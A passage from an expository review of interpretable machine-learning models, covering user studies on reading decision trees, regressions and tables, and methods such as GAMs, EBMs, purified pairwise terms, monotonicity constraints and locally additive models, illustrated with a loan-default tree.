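Piltaver and colleagues also found that the most important factor in how hard a question is was question depth, which they define as the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to reach to answer it. In the classification task, they made 18 comparisons between questions of different depth while keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches per split the same. Greater depth significantly increased answering time in 13 of them and perceived difficulty in 16. It had no effect on accuracy, which was close to 100% anyway.

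The number of leaves mattered less for these questions, since a person who needs a leaf near the top can ignore the rest of the tree. But when people rated how easy 11 whole trees were to understand, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves. The number of leaves also came closer to question depth in importance when people checked statements or looked for unusual properties, because those tasks involve more of the tree. This suggests that depth is a good guide to how hard local questions are, while the number of leaves is a better guide for global ones.

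Depth alone is not enough to measure how hard a global question is. In the loan tree, where the deepest leaf is three splits down, a question about one applicant with high income and short tenure has a depth of 3. The question of how debt affects the prediction across the whole tree also has a depth of 3, but answering it requires reading all five leaves instead of one.

Another measure of difficulty is the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, count three operations for each split on a path and two more at the leaf. In their example tree, which has only two variables, one case passes through five splits and takes 17 operations, while another passes through ten and takes 32.

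Operation counts can be added up over several paths, unlike question depth. One prediction from the loan tree takes 8 or 11 operations. Finding the effect of debt takes three comparisons between pairs of predictions, or 54 operations, and finding the effect of income takes four, or 70 operations. These totals leave out the subtractions and the work of choosing the right pairs. Slack and colleagues used the count only for single cases, so nobody knows yet whether it predicts how often people get a variable's effect wrong.

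Harder questions may slow people down before they reduce accuracy. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in all, in which people read sets of if-then rules. More complex rules made people slower but had no significant effect on accuracy.

### Trees against regressions

Slack and colleagues compared how well people could work out the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full attempt. Each person saw all three models in random order. The variables were named with letters, so people couldn't use background knowledge. People first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one case, then said what the output would be after a small change to one variable. Someone guessing at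 random would get either question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

Assuming people either knew the answer or guessed at random, about 55% knew what the tree would predict after the change, compared with about 25% for the regression and 7% for the neural network.

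People took noticeably longer to run neural networks than trees or regressions, in some cases more than 30 minutes. With every model, they spent much less time on the changed case than on the original one, which suggests that they did not run the whole model again. Accuracy clearly fell for trees as the number of operations rose, but showed no clear trend for regressions and neural networks, possibly because their operation counts covered a narrower range.

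Both questions were local, which suited the tree. To run the regression, people had to do its arithmetic on a worksheet. One worksheet had coefficients of 0.2 for a, −0.09 for b, −0.26 for c, 0 for d and −0.21 for e. These coefficients show that raising a always raises the score and that d has no effect, but neither question was about that. The sign of a coefficient is often not enough to answer even the question about the changed case, because the person has to know whether the score crosses the cutoff. The experiment is good evidence that people can run a small tree more reliably than a small regression, but it provides little evidence about which one gives them a better idea of a variable's effect.

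The advantage of trees did not appear in a later experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They divided 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, between a logistic regression (101 people) and a decision tree (99). Both models predicted whether someone was at high risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. In one task, people saw the complete model, as a drawing of the tree or as an equation with a table of coefficients, and marked a statement about how it worked as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only 50% answered correctly. Across all the tasks of this kind, there was no significant difference between the tree and the regression.

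The people in this experiment were much less accurate than those who checked statements about animals. The two groups had different training and checked different statements about different models, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. But the result gives us reason not to assume that ordinary borrowers or patients can read a tree as well as computing students can.

### Recent experiments on following a tree

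Experiments with trees still tend to test single predictions. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), the tree imitates a neural network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty people each received the tree and four game situations, and had to work out which action the tree would give for each situation. Qian and colleagues measured accuracy, response time and trust.

This is the same skill as classifying an animal, except that the variables are numbers with no recognisable meaning. The experiment did not include a regression for comparison. It is also hard to tell which tree the participants read, because the published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the first split in the published tree depends on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

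Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used decision trees to teach people to recognise cases where a doctor should suspect cancer and order further tests. More rules give people more knowledge but can also overload them. Characteristics of the tree correlated with how well people understood it, so the researchers trained a model to predict comprehension and used it to select trees that would be easier to learn from. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, selecting trees this way significantly improved people's understanding and their classifications.

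That is more direct than limiting the number of leaves and hoping the result is readable. But the goal was still to classify cases correctly, and the tree that does this best may hide a variable's effect, for example by leaving out a branch for the few patients in whom the effect reverses.

### Tables instead of trees

A model's layout, as well as its content, affects how well people read it. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, summarises a 2011 experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues compared trees, lists of rules and decision tables. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements about a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

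The students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident in every format. Logical questions, such as checking a statement, were considerably harder than classifying a case.

A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. The experiment doesn't show why tables did better, but we can see one likely advantage by arranging the loan tree's predictions in a table with a column for each level of debt.

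| Income | Job tenure | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | 20% | 60% |
| Low | Long | 20% | 60% |
| High | Short | 25% | 15% |
| High | Long | 7% | 7% |

Each row now holds one comparison, with income and tenure fixed. The reversal in the third row and the lack of any effect in the fourth are easy to see. This layout suits questions about debt, but someone interested in income would want income in the columns. Tables also grow quickly, since a full table for ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 predictions.

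The way a tree is displayed can also affect how easy it is to read. In the study with animals, people found a tree printed as plain text harder to understand than a coloured diagram with the same content. The average rating was 2.31 in favour of the diagram, on a scale where 3 meant "much more comprehensible".

### When a model states the direction

The global question can be very easy if a model has a fixed direction for each variable. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) began with formulas that predict loan default and online fraud by multiplying variables raised to different powers. They cut the loan formula from 42 variables to seven and rewrote it as an if-then rule, a points score and a simple count of conditions. The if-then rule predicts default when seven conditions hold, including high total interest received and a low total payment. Another condition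 is high income, so anyone can read the direction of income's effect from the rule, even though few people would guess it.

Thirty-six people took part, most of them finance professionals or AI researchers. When asked how a stated condition affected the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the form. This is a global question because the direction of a variable's effect is the same for every borrower, even though its size in the formula depends on the other variables. To answer it, the reader only has to look at the sign of an exponent or at the word "high" or "low".

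These scores therefore support the claim that people can read the direction of a variable's effect when the effect has a single direction. They don't measure how well people read trees, where the direction of debt's effect may differ between branches.

Simplifying the formula also made its predictions worse. On a scale where a random ranking of loans gets about 0.10 and a perfect one gets 1, the seven-variable formula got 0.885, the if-then rule got 0.642 and the points score got 0.329. A person could read the points score correctly and still know little about how the original formula ranks borrowers.

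People also infer the direction of a variable's effect from explanations that don't show it. Xuan and colleagues showed participants a bar chart of importance scores, which don't indicate whether a variable raises or lowers the prediction. When participants judged statements such as "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk", fewer than 39% chose the correct answer, "cannot infer". Across the different kinds of explanation, people who made this kind of mistake were more confident than those who avoided it. A chart of importance scores may therefore be worse than no chart for a lender who wants to tell customers how debt affects the model's prediction.

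### When the effect depends on another variable

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the problem of reading a variable's effect when it depends on other variables, though it used curves and heatmaps instead of trees. In it, 25 people had to say how the predicted number of bicycle rentals would change with the hour, which depends on the type of day. In one of the paper's models, moving from 8 to 10 in the morning lowers the prediction by 353 rentals on working days and raises it by 134 on days off.

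Participants answered once from a plot with a separate curve for each condition, such as working days and days off. They also answered from a display with one overall curve for the hour and heatmaps showing how the hour combined with other variables.

| Participants | Separate curves | Overall curve and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 54% | 34% |
| 13 with advanced or expert knowledge of machine learning | 65% | 31% |

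The overall difference was statistically significant. The gap was widest on a question about how many hours must pass before the prediction falls, which 40% answered correctly from the curves and 12% from the heatmaps.

We can calculate from these figures that the other 12 participants averaged about 42% with the curves and 37% with the heatmaps, so nearly all of the curves' advantage came from people who already knew the field. The study is small and did not balance the order of the two displays, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The low scores are at least as informative as the gap, since people got almost half the questions wrong even with a separate curve for each condition.

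Some heatmaps are easier to read. Xuan and colleagues used a similar two-dimensional chart, which showed how one person's predicted class would change if two of their measurements changed, and 85% of answers were correct on statements about what it showed. The chart gave the model's final output, so people didn't have to add anything up. In the bicycle study, people had to combine the heatmaps with a curve, much as a reader of a formula with product terms has to combine several coefficients.

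People with experience in machine learning can still have trouble reading interactions. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for examining the interactions behind single predictions, and tests it with people who all had a lot of machine learning experience. They quickly understood how it displayed a subset of cases for one variable. Some needed help when it added more variables, and the display of interaction effects gave them the most trouble.

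### Testing a variable's overall effect

Participants in these experiments were never asked to work out a variable's effect throughout a tree with interactions. Xuan and colleagues describe the study by Huysmans and colleagues as testing whether people could identify a variable's influence, but participants checked a ready-made statement, which is easier than finding the effect themselves. Xuan and colleagues also mention an experiment by Bell and colleagues, who used a linear regression and a decision tree and asked people for the most important variable. That question also concerns the whole model, but the answer doesn't include the direction of the variable's effect.

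A suitable experiment could ask four questions about the same model. For debt in the loan tree, they would be:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What is the prediction for high income, short tenure and high debt? | 15% |
| How would it change if debt were low? | It would rise by 10 points |
| For which applicants does high debt raise the prediction, lower it or change nothing? | It raises it at low income, lowers it at high income with short tenure, and changes nothing at high income with long tenure |
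| What is the average effect of high debt if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common? | +17.5 points |

Existing experiments with trees cover the first two questions but not the third. People could answer the third separately for each of the four combinations of income and tenure. Anyone who assumed that high debt is always bad would get two of the four right, so the researchers should also record whether each person noticed the reversal. They could replace the variables' names with letters, as Slack and colleagues did, to prevent such assumptions.

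Asking the same questions about income would test whether the variable at the top of the tree is the hardest to read. If difficulty depends on question depth, income and debt should be equally hard, since both require the deepest leaves, but if it depends on the number of comparisons, income should be harder.

Comparing the loan tree with an additive regression would be unfair, because the two models make different predictions. A better design would use two sets of predictions, one with interactions and one without, and show each set both as a tree and as an exact formula, with product terms where needed. If formulas helped people only with the set without interactions, the advantage would come from additivity. If they helped with both, the way people read a formula, which Räz contrasts with the way they read a tree, would matter even without additivity.

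Each person should see only one of the four versions, so that no one carries an answer over from one to another. The experiment would need roughly 150 people per version, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Slack and colleagues found between trees and regressions on the changed case (77% against 62%). A fifth group could receive the table with a column for each level of debt, to show how much of the difficulty comes from the interaction and how much from finding the right leaves.

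## Models that allow interactions and still show each variable's effect

An analyst who wants people to see each variable's effect can choose a model that shows it directly. An additive model does this by excluding interactions. Other models allow some interactions, but they have more plots to study or predict less accurately.

### Curves without interactions

Statisticians call an additive model with a curve for each variable a generalized additive model, or GAM:

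$$g(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[y \mid x]$ is the expected outcome for a case with values $x$. The function $g$ usually converts probabilities to log-odds, but it leaves the expected outcome unchanged if the outcome is an ordinary number. The reader gets one plot per variable, and each plot holds for every case on the scale of $g$.

Trees can supply the curves if each tree has only one split. Suppose three such trees split on debt. One adds 2 points above \$5,000, another adds 4 above \$12,000, and the third subtracts 1 above \$30,000. Their sum is a staircase with levels of 0, 2, 6 and 5. Trees that split on income add up to a separate staircase. No tree contains two variables, so the model has no interactions, even with thousands of trees. A hundred one-split trees reduce to a few curves, which are much easier to read than one tree with a hundred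 splits.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular GAM of this type. It uses boosting, in which each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier trees. The EBM improves each variable's curve in turn.

A readable term can expose a dangerous pattern. Lengerich and colleagues mention a 2015 GAM in which Caruana and colleagues found that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of death. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated these patients more intensively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would put patients with asthma at risk. In a GAM, the whole effect of asthma is a single term, so a doctor can object to it and an analyst can correct it. A tree might show the same pattern on only one branch out of thirty.

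Curves don't help with the loan tree, because a straight line can already describe the effect of a variable with only two values. A GAM for probabilities is therefore the same as the earlier additive model, in which high debt adds 17.5 points for everyone.

### Adding pairs of variables

The next step is to add terms for some pairs of variables:

$$g(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

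Researchers call this model a GA²M. Sums of trees with two levels of splits have the same form, because each path splits on at most two variables. The pairwise version of the EBM fits the single-variable curves first and then adds pairs that reduce the remaining error.

The reader sees each pair as a heatmap and has to combine it with the curves. In the bicycle rental example from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heatmaps. Moving from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day lowers this model's prediction by 257 to 430 rentals in the middle 90% of cases. A reader has to look up both hours in all seven heatmaps to find the drop for one case.

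A pairwise model fits the loan tree closely. Its predictions are off by only 1.25 points for each kind of applicant, because it leaves out only the small joint interaction of all three variables. But its effects for debt are less tidy than the tree's:

| Applicant | Effect of high debt in the tree | In the pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, short tenure | +40 | +37.5 |
| Low income, long tenure | +40 | +42.5 |
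| High income, short tenure | −10 | −7.5 |
| High income, long tenure | 0 | −2.5 |

The reversal is still there. However, debt now affects the model's predictions for applicants whose predictions in the tree did not depend on it, and tenure seems to matter a little at low income.

### Why pairwise terms need purifying

As in the functional ANOVA, many different sets of terms give a pairwise model the same predictions. Take the earlier example with predictions of 10% when A and B are both 0, 20% when only A is 1, 40% when only B is 1, and 30% when both are 1. Here are three ways to write it as a sum:

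| Term | First version | Second version | Purified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| A's term, for A = 0 and A = 1 | 0, +10 | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |
| B's term, for B = 0 and B = 1 | 0, +30 | 0, +10 | −10, +10 |
| Pair term, both 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Pair term, only A is 1 | 0 | +20 | +5 |
| Pair term, only B is 1 | 0 | +20 | +5 |
| Pair term, both 1 | −20 | +20 | −5 |

A reader who looked only at A's own term would conclude that A raises the prediction in the first version and lowers it in the second. Both conclusions come only from how the software happened to divide the sum.

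Purification solves this by applying the functional ANOVA's rule that every row and column of the pair term must average zero. In the first version, the two entries with B = 1 are 0 and −20, so we move their average of −10 into B's term. Then the entries with A = 0 are 0 and 10, and those with A = 1 are 0 and −10. We move their averages, 5 and −5, into A's term, which becomes 5 for both values. Finally, we move the averages of A's and B's terms into the constant, which gives the purified version.

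A adds 10 points in half the cases and subtracts 10 in the other half, so its purified term is flat and the reader still needs the pair term to see the reversal.

The problem also occurs with real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained two-level boosted trees to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Before purification, many single-variable effects had the opposite sign to those in other models, and purification made them much more consistent. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified heatmap for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Fitting the curves before the pairs, as the EBM does, reduces the problem, but purification still considerably changed the EBM's curve for blood urea nitrogen in a model of deaths in intensive care.

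### Forbidding reversals

A monotonicity constraint limits interactions differently, by requiring that the prediction never fall, or never rise, when a certain variable rises and the others stay the same. Tree algorithms can enforce this by rejecting splits that would break the rule, and XGBoost and other boosting libraries offer it as an option. The variable can still interact with others, but its effect can't change sign.

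Suppose the lender requires that high debt never lowers predicted default. The algorithm then can't make the loan tree's last split, so the leaves of 25% and 15% merge into one of 20%. High debt now adds 40 percentage points at low income and nothing at high income. Readers can tell the direction of its effect without tracing a path through the tree, but the size still depends on income.

Using the constraint means assuming that the reversal is due to chance, which is quite possible with 1,000 applicants. If it is, merging the leaves improves the tree. If the reversal is real, the tree now predicts a 20% default rate for a group that defaults 25% of the time, and a lender with a cutoff of 22% would accept applicants it would have rejected using the original tree.

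Without a constraint, a reader can check the direction of a variable's effect in a GAM by looking at whether the variable's curve ever falls, but in a pairwise model they have to compare the curve with every row of every heatmap that involves the variable. For the bicycle data, the pairwise model's prediction falls every hour from 6 to 11 p.m. in 97% of cases on working days and 78% on days off, and nobody could see this from the model's plots.

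### Trees with a model in each leaf

A tree can also hold a small regression in each leaf instead of a single prediction. The splits define the groups, and each group has its own coefficients. An interaction appears as a difference in a variable's coefficient between two leaves.

In 2008, Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik published a general method of this kind, model-based recursive partitioning. It fits a regression to all the cases and tests whether the coefficients shift as some other variable changes. If they do, it splits the cases on the variable associated with the clearest shift and repeats the process in each part.

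In this form, the loan tree has the same groups for debt as the earlier regional summary, but each leaf also gives a prediction:

```
Is income high?
├── No:  20% default, plus 40 points if debt is high
└── Yes: Is job tenure long?
         ├── Yes:  7% default
         └── No:   25% default, minus 10 points if debt is high
```

This makes exactly the same predictions as the original. Stopping after the first split gives a simpler model with two leaves. It uses the formula above for low-income applicants. For high-income applicants, it predicts 22.5%, minus 5 points for high debt and minus 13 points for long tenure.

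| Model of the loan population | Effects of high debt | Largest error, in points | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | +17.5 | 17 | 65% |
| Tree in which debt can't lower the risk | +40, 0 | 5 | 98.4% |
| Two leaves with additive models | +40, −5 | 2.5 | 99.2% |
| Additive with all pairs | +37.5, +42.5, −7.5, −2.5 | 1.25 | 99.6% |
| Three leaves with regressions | +40, −10, 0 | 0 | 100% |

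Of the first four models, the pairwise model predicts most accurately, but none of its four debt effects is exactly right. The two-leaf model gives the right debt effect for half of the applicants. A small prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will get the effects right.

The main drawback of leaf models is that all the variables share one set of groups. In the bicycle data, the effect of the hour differs between working days and days off, while the effect of humidity doesn't depend on any other variable. A shared tree would still estimate humidity's effect separately for each type of day, using fewer cases for each estimate.

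### Locally additive models

The same paper on bicycle rentals proposes giving every variable its own groups. In its conditionally additive local models (CALMs), each variable can have several curves, and a small tree built from the other variables decides which one applies:

$$g(\mathrm{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j^{(r_j(x_{-j}))}(x_j).$$

The function $r_j$ gives the region that a case belongs to for variable $j$. At 8 in the morning, for example, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off, while humidity has a single curve for all cases.

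The method chooses the regions before it fits the final curves:

1. It trains an accurate but unreadable reference model, by default with XGBoost.
2. For each variable, it measures how much the reference model's individual curves differ from case to case. The half of the variables with the most varied curves go on to the next step.
3. For each of these, it grows a tree over the other variables, at most two levels deep, using splits that make the curves within each group more alike. A split has to reduce their spread by more than 5%.
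4. It keeps the tree that does most to reproduce the reference model's predictions, then the one that adds most to the first, and so on. It stops when no tree would explain another 1% of their variance.
5. It fits all the curves to the original data by boosting, using only the cases in a curve's region to update that curve.

GADGET also splits individual curves into groups of similar ones to find regional effects after training, but a CALM makes its own predictions. It uses the reference model only to find the regions, so it can't detect an interaction that the reference model didn't capture.

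The fourth step matters because an interaction shows up in both of its variables, so the third step may produce a candidate tree for each variable, even though one tree is usually enough to represent the interaction.

#### Hidden jumps

Keeping one tree makes the other variable's effect harder to read. In the bicycle model, the effects of temperature and year differ between the night and the rest of the day, and their curves switch between 6 and 7 in the morning. If the hour changes from 6 to 7, the prediction changes by the amount shown on the hour's curve plus a jump of 36 to 334 rentals. The plot marks the switch with a dotted line and an arrow. The hour's curve gives the exact change in the prediction only when the hour doesn't cross such a line.

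A CALM can represent the loan tree exactly by giving debt three curves, one for each group in the earlier tree with regressions. But those curves start at 20%, 7% and 25%, so they include the effects of income and tenure, whose own curves can be flat. Someone who looks up income finds a flat curve and a warning of a jump of between −53 and +5 points.

The default rules wouldn't choose this version. If we apply them to our population and assume that the reference model has learned the loan tree perfectly, they select the tree for income first, because its four groups reproduce every prediction. The tree for debt then adds nothing, so they leave it out. The reader gets four exact statements about income, but only a range for debt, from −10 to +40 points. A lender who mainly cares about debt would have to override the selection.

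This is a bigger problem for yes-or-no variables than for numerical ones, because any change in a yes-or-no variable crosses the line, while most small changes in a numerical variable such as the hour don't.

#### How many curves, and how accurate

On average across 24 public datasets, CALMs added about eight curves to those of a GAM, while the pairwise EBM added about 15 heatmaps. In the paper, one model counts as better than another only if their average results differ by more than the larger of their standard deviations over five test samples.

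| CALM compared with | Better | Level | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive EBM | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Pairwise EBM | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 6 | 15 |

The datasets differ widely in how much interactions matter. The first four rows of the next table show typical prediction errors, so lower is better. The last two show percentages of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Additive EBM | CALM | Pairwise EBM | XGBoost | Curves CALM added |
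|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 | 4.4 |
| Parkinson's motor score | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 | 15.4 |
| Power plant output | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 0 |
| Customers who leave | 88.7% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 11.8 |
| Home-equity credit | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 3.0 |

On the credit data, the additive model does as well as any of the others, so a lender would gain nothing from interactions. On the bicycle data, leaving interactions out more than doubles XGBoost's error.

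Deeper trees make CALMs more accurate but harder to read, since each level can double the number of curves for a variable. Across the regression datasets where XGBoost beat the additive EBM, CALMs closed a median of 17% of the gap between the two with one level, 37% with two and 49% with three.

Simulations in the paper help explain when regions work better than pairs. In one, the curve for $x_3$ depends on the signs of both $x_1$ and $x_2$. The additive model explains 48% of the variance, the pairwise model 71% and the CALM 99%. In another, the effect of $x_2$ changes gradually as $x_3$ rises. The pairwise model does slightly better than the CALM here, 97% against 96%, because the CALM has to split $x_3$ into four ranges with one curve for each. Regions suit effects that switch at a threshold, including interactions of three variables, while heatmaps suit gradual changes involving two.

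The regions are fairly stable. When the researchers refitted CALMs on five overlapping samples, 71% of the variables had the same full set of conditions in all five models. That figure includes variables that never needed a split, so the percentage may be lower among those that did.

### Sums of small trees and products of curves

Another approach adds up the outputs of a few small trees, which can have more than two levels. Variables that never share a tree can't interact, and each separate effect has its own tree. The earlier example with five equal effects needs 32 leaves in a single tree but only five one-split trees in a sum. A sum can also avoid many of the repeated subtrees that make a single tree long.

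Methods differ in when they start a new tree. Chi (2024), in *Analyze Additive and Interaction Effects via Collaborative Trees*, explains that boosting finishes one tree before starting the next, whereas FIGS (fast interpretable greedy-tree sums) uses the data to choose at each step whether to extend an existing tree or start another. Chi's method splits every tree once before it deepens any, to find the additive effects first. Reptile eggs show why both additive effects and interactions matter. In most species, warmer eggs produce a larger share of females, which is largely an additive effect of temperature, but a few species follow a different pattern.

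Writing the loan tree as a sum of trees doesn't simplify it, because income, debt and tenure interact jointly, so at least one tree must have all three on a path. Even when the trees in a sum are small, a reader has to find every tree that uses a variable to work out its effect.

In Friedman's function trees, each node below the top holds a curve for one variable. Each term is the product of the curves on the path from the top to a node, and the prediction is the sum of the terms. A tree with nine curves explains 97% of the variance for the simulated function from earlier, which has a separate curve for $x_3$ and two- and three-way interactions. The reader can interpret the curve for $x_3$ directly but has to multiply curves to see the rest of the function.

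A function tree for a robot arm uses only two of 32 variables and explains 97% of the variance. On a scale where predicting the average for every case gives an error of 1, its error was 0.18, compared with 0.21 for XGBoost. On the bicycle data, the function tree's error was 0.34 and XGBoost's was 0.37. Friedman chose these examples to illustrate the method and tuned only the size of the XGBoost models, so the results don't show that function trees are generally more accurate.

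### Splits with several thresholds

A tree can need fewer splits if each split can divide cases by any pattern in one variable, as in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025). For example, a single split could send applicants with debts below \$2,000 or above \$30,000 to the left and everyone else to the right. One small plot shows the whole pattern. On a toy dataset, two such splits replace six ordinary ones. Upadhya and Cohen also prove that these trees never need more splits than ordinary trees, and that for some functions the number of splits saved can be arbitrarily large.

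Complicated patterns would defeat the purpose, so a later method limits them. Upadhya and Cohen (2026), in *Literati*, search for the tree that minimises

$$\text{errors} + \sum_{\text{splits}} \big[\lambda + \alpha \cdot (\text{number of thresholds})\big],$$

with a cap on the thresholds in any one split. A cap of one gives an ordinary tree. On 24 datasets, the method was more accurate than other leading tree methods, on both the training data and new cases.

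These splits help most when a variable's effect goes up and then down again. A two-way split produces only two groups, so a steady rise over four levels, like the effect of length in Gries's linguistic example, still needs several splits or a split with more branches. The method also does little for interactions. A yes-or-no variable has only one possible threshold, so the loan tree would not change, and debt's effect would remain spread over the same branches.

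### The cost in accuracy

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on 216 real datasets. They tuned each method for each dataset and limited ordinary trees to six levels to keep them readable.

For numeric outcomes, the methods differed clearly in accuracy. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were the most accurate. Additive neural networks and regressions with product terms came next, then single trees, and plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart in accuracy. Billa and colleagues also could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best for these outcomes, so an analyst has to try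 several.

These results suggest that a single tree, besides making effects harder to read, is often less accurate than an EBM when the outcome is a number. The comparison didn't include unrestricted models, but the tests of CALMs on 24 datasets did. In those tests, XGBoost beat the additive EBM on 12 of the 14 datasets with numerical outcomes, but on only five of the 10 with yes-or-no outcomes. A lender who predicts default may therefore lose little or no accuracy by using an additive model, though the lender would have to check this on its own data.

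Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce especially simple models also took much longer to train.

### When many variables interact at once

All of these models rely on interactions being few or simple to show each variable's effect clearly. If the effect of debt were different for every combination of ten yes-or-no variables, with no pattern, an accurate list of its effects would have 1,024 entries. Curves, heatmaps and leaf models could rearrange this list but not shorten it. According to the paper on CALMs, a variable whose effect depends on many others gets so many curves and dotted lines that its plot becomes hard to read.

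Friedman's simulated function shows how leaving out higher-order interactions can mislead. For its three-way term, $15(x_4+0.4)(x_5-0.6)(x_6+0.2)$, the mixed derivative in $x_4$ and $x_5$ is $15(x_6+0.2)$. This derivative is −27 when $x_6$ is −2, 3 when $x_6$ is 0, and 33 when $x_6$ is 2. Its average over $x_6$ is only 3, so a heatmap of $x_4$ and $x_5$ makes the two variables look as if they barely interact.

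An interaction among four variables is even harder to display. Friedman also modelled how long a graphics chip takes to multiply two matrices, given 14 settings. Forbidding the interaction among four of these settings made the predictions clearly worse. Friedman needed nine heatmaps to show this interaction, one for each combination of values of two of the settings. Most were nearly blank because the interaction mattered mainly when one setting was at its highest value. So an interaction of many variables can still have a short description if it is confined to a small group of cases.

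It is uncertain how often the objection applies. Friedman found that many popular public datasets needed only additive effects or a few interactions between pairs of variables. But CALMs with three levels of splits, which allow interactions of up to four variables, closed only about half of the gap to XGBoost on the datasets with numerical outcomes. Complex interactions may account for part of the remaining gap. Gradual interactions between two variables probably account for some of it too, since the pairwise EBM often did better than the standard two-level CALMs.
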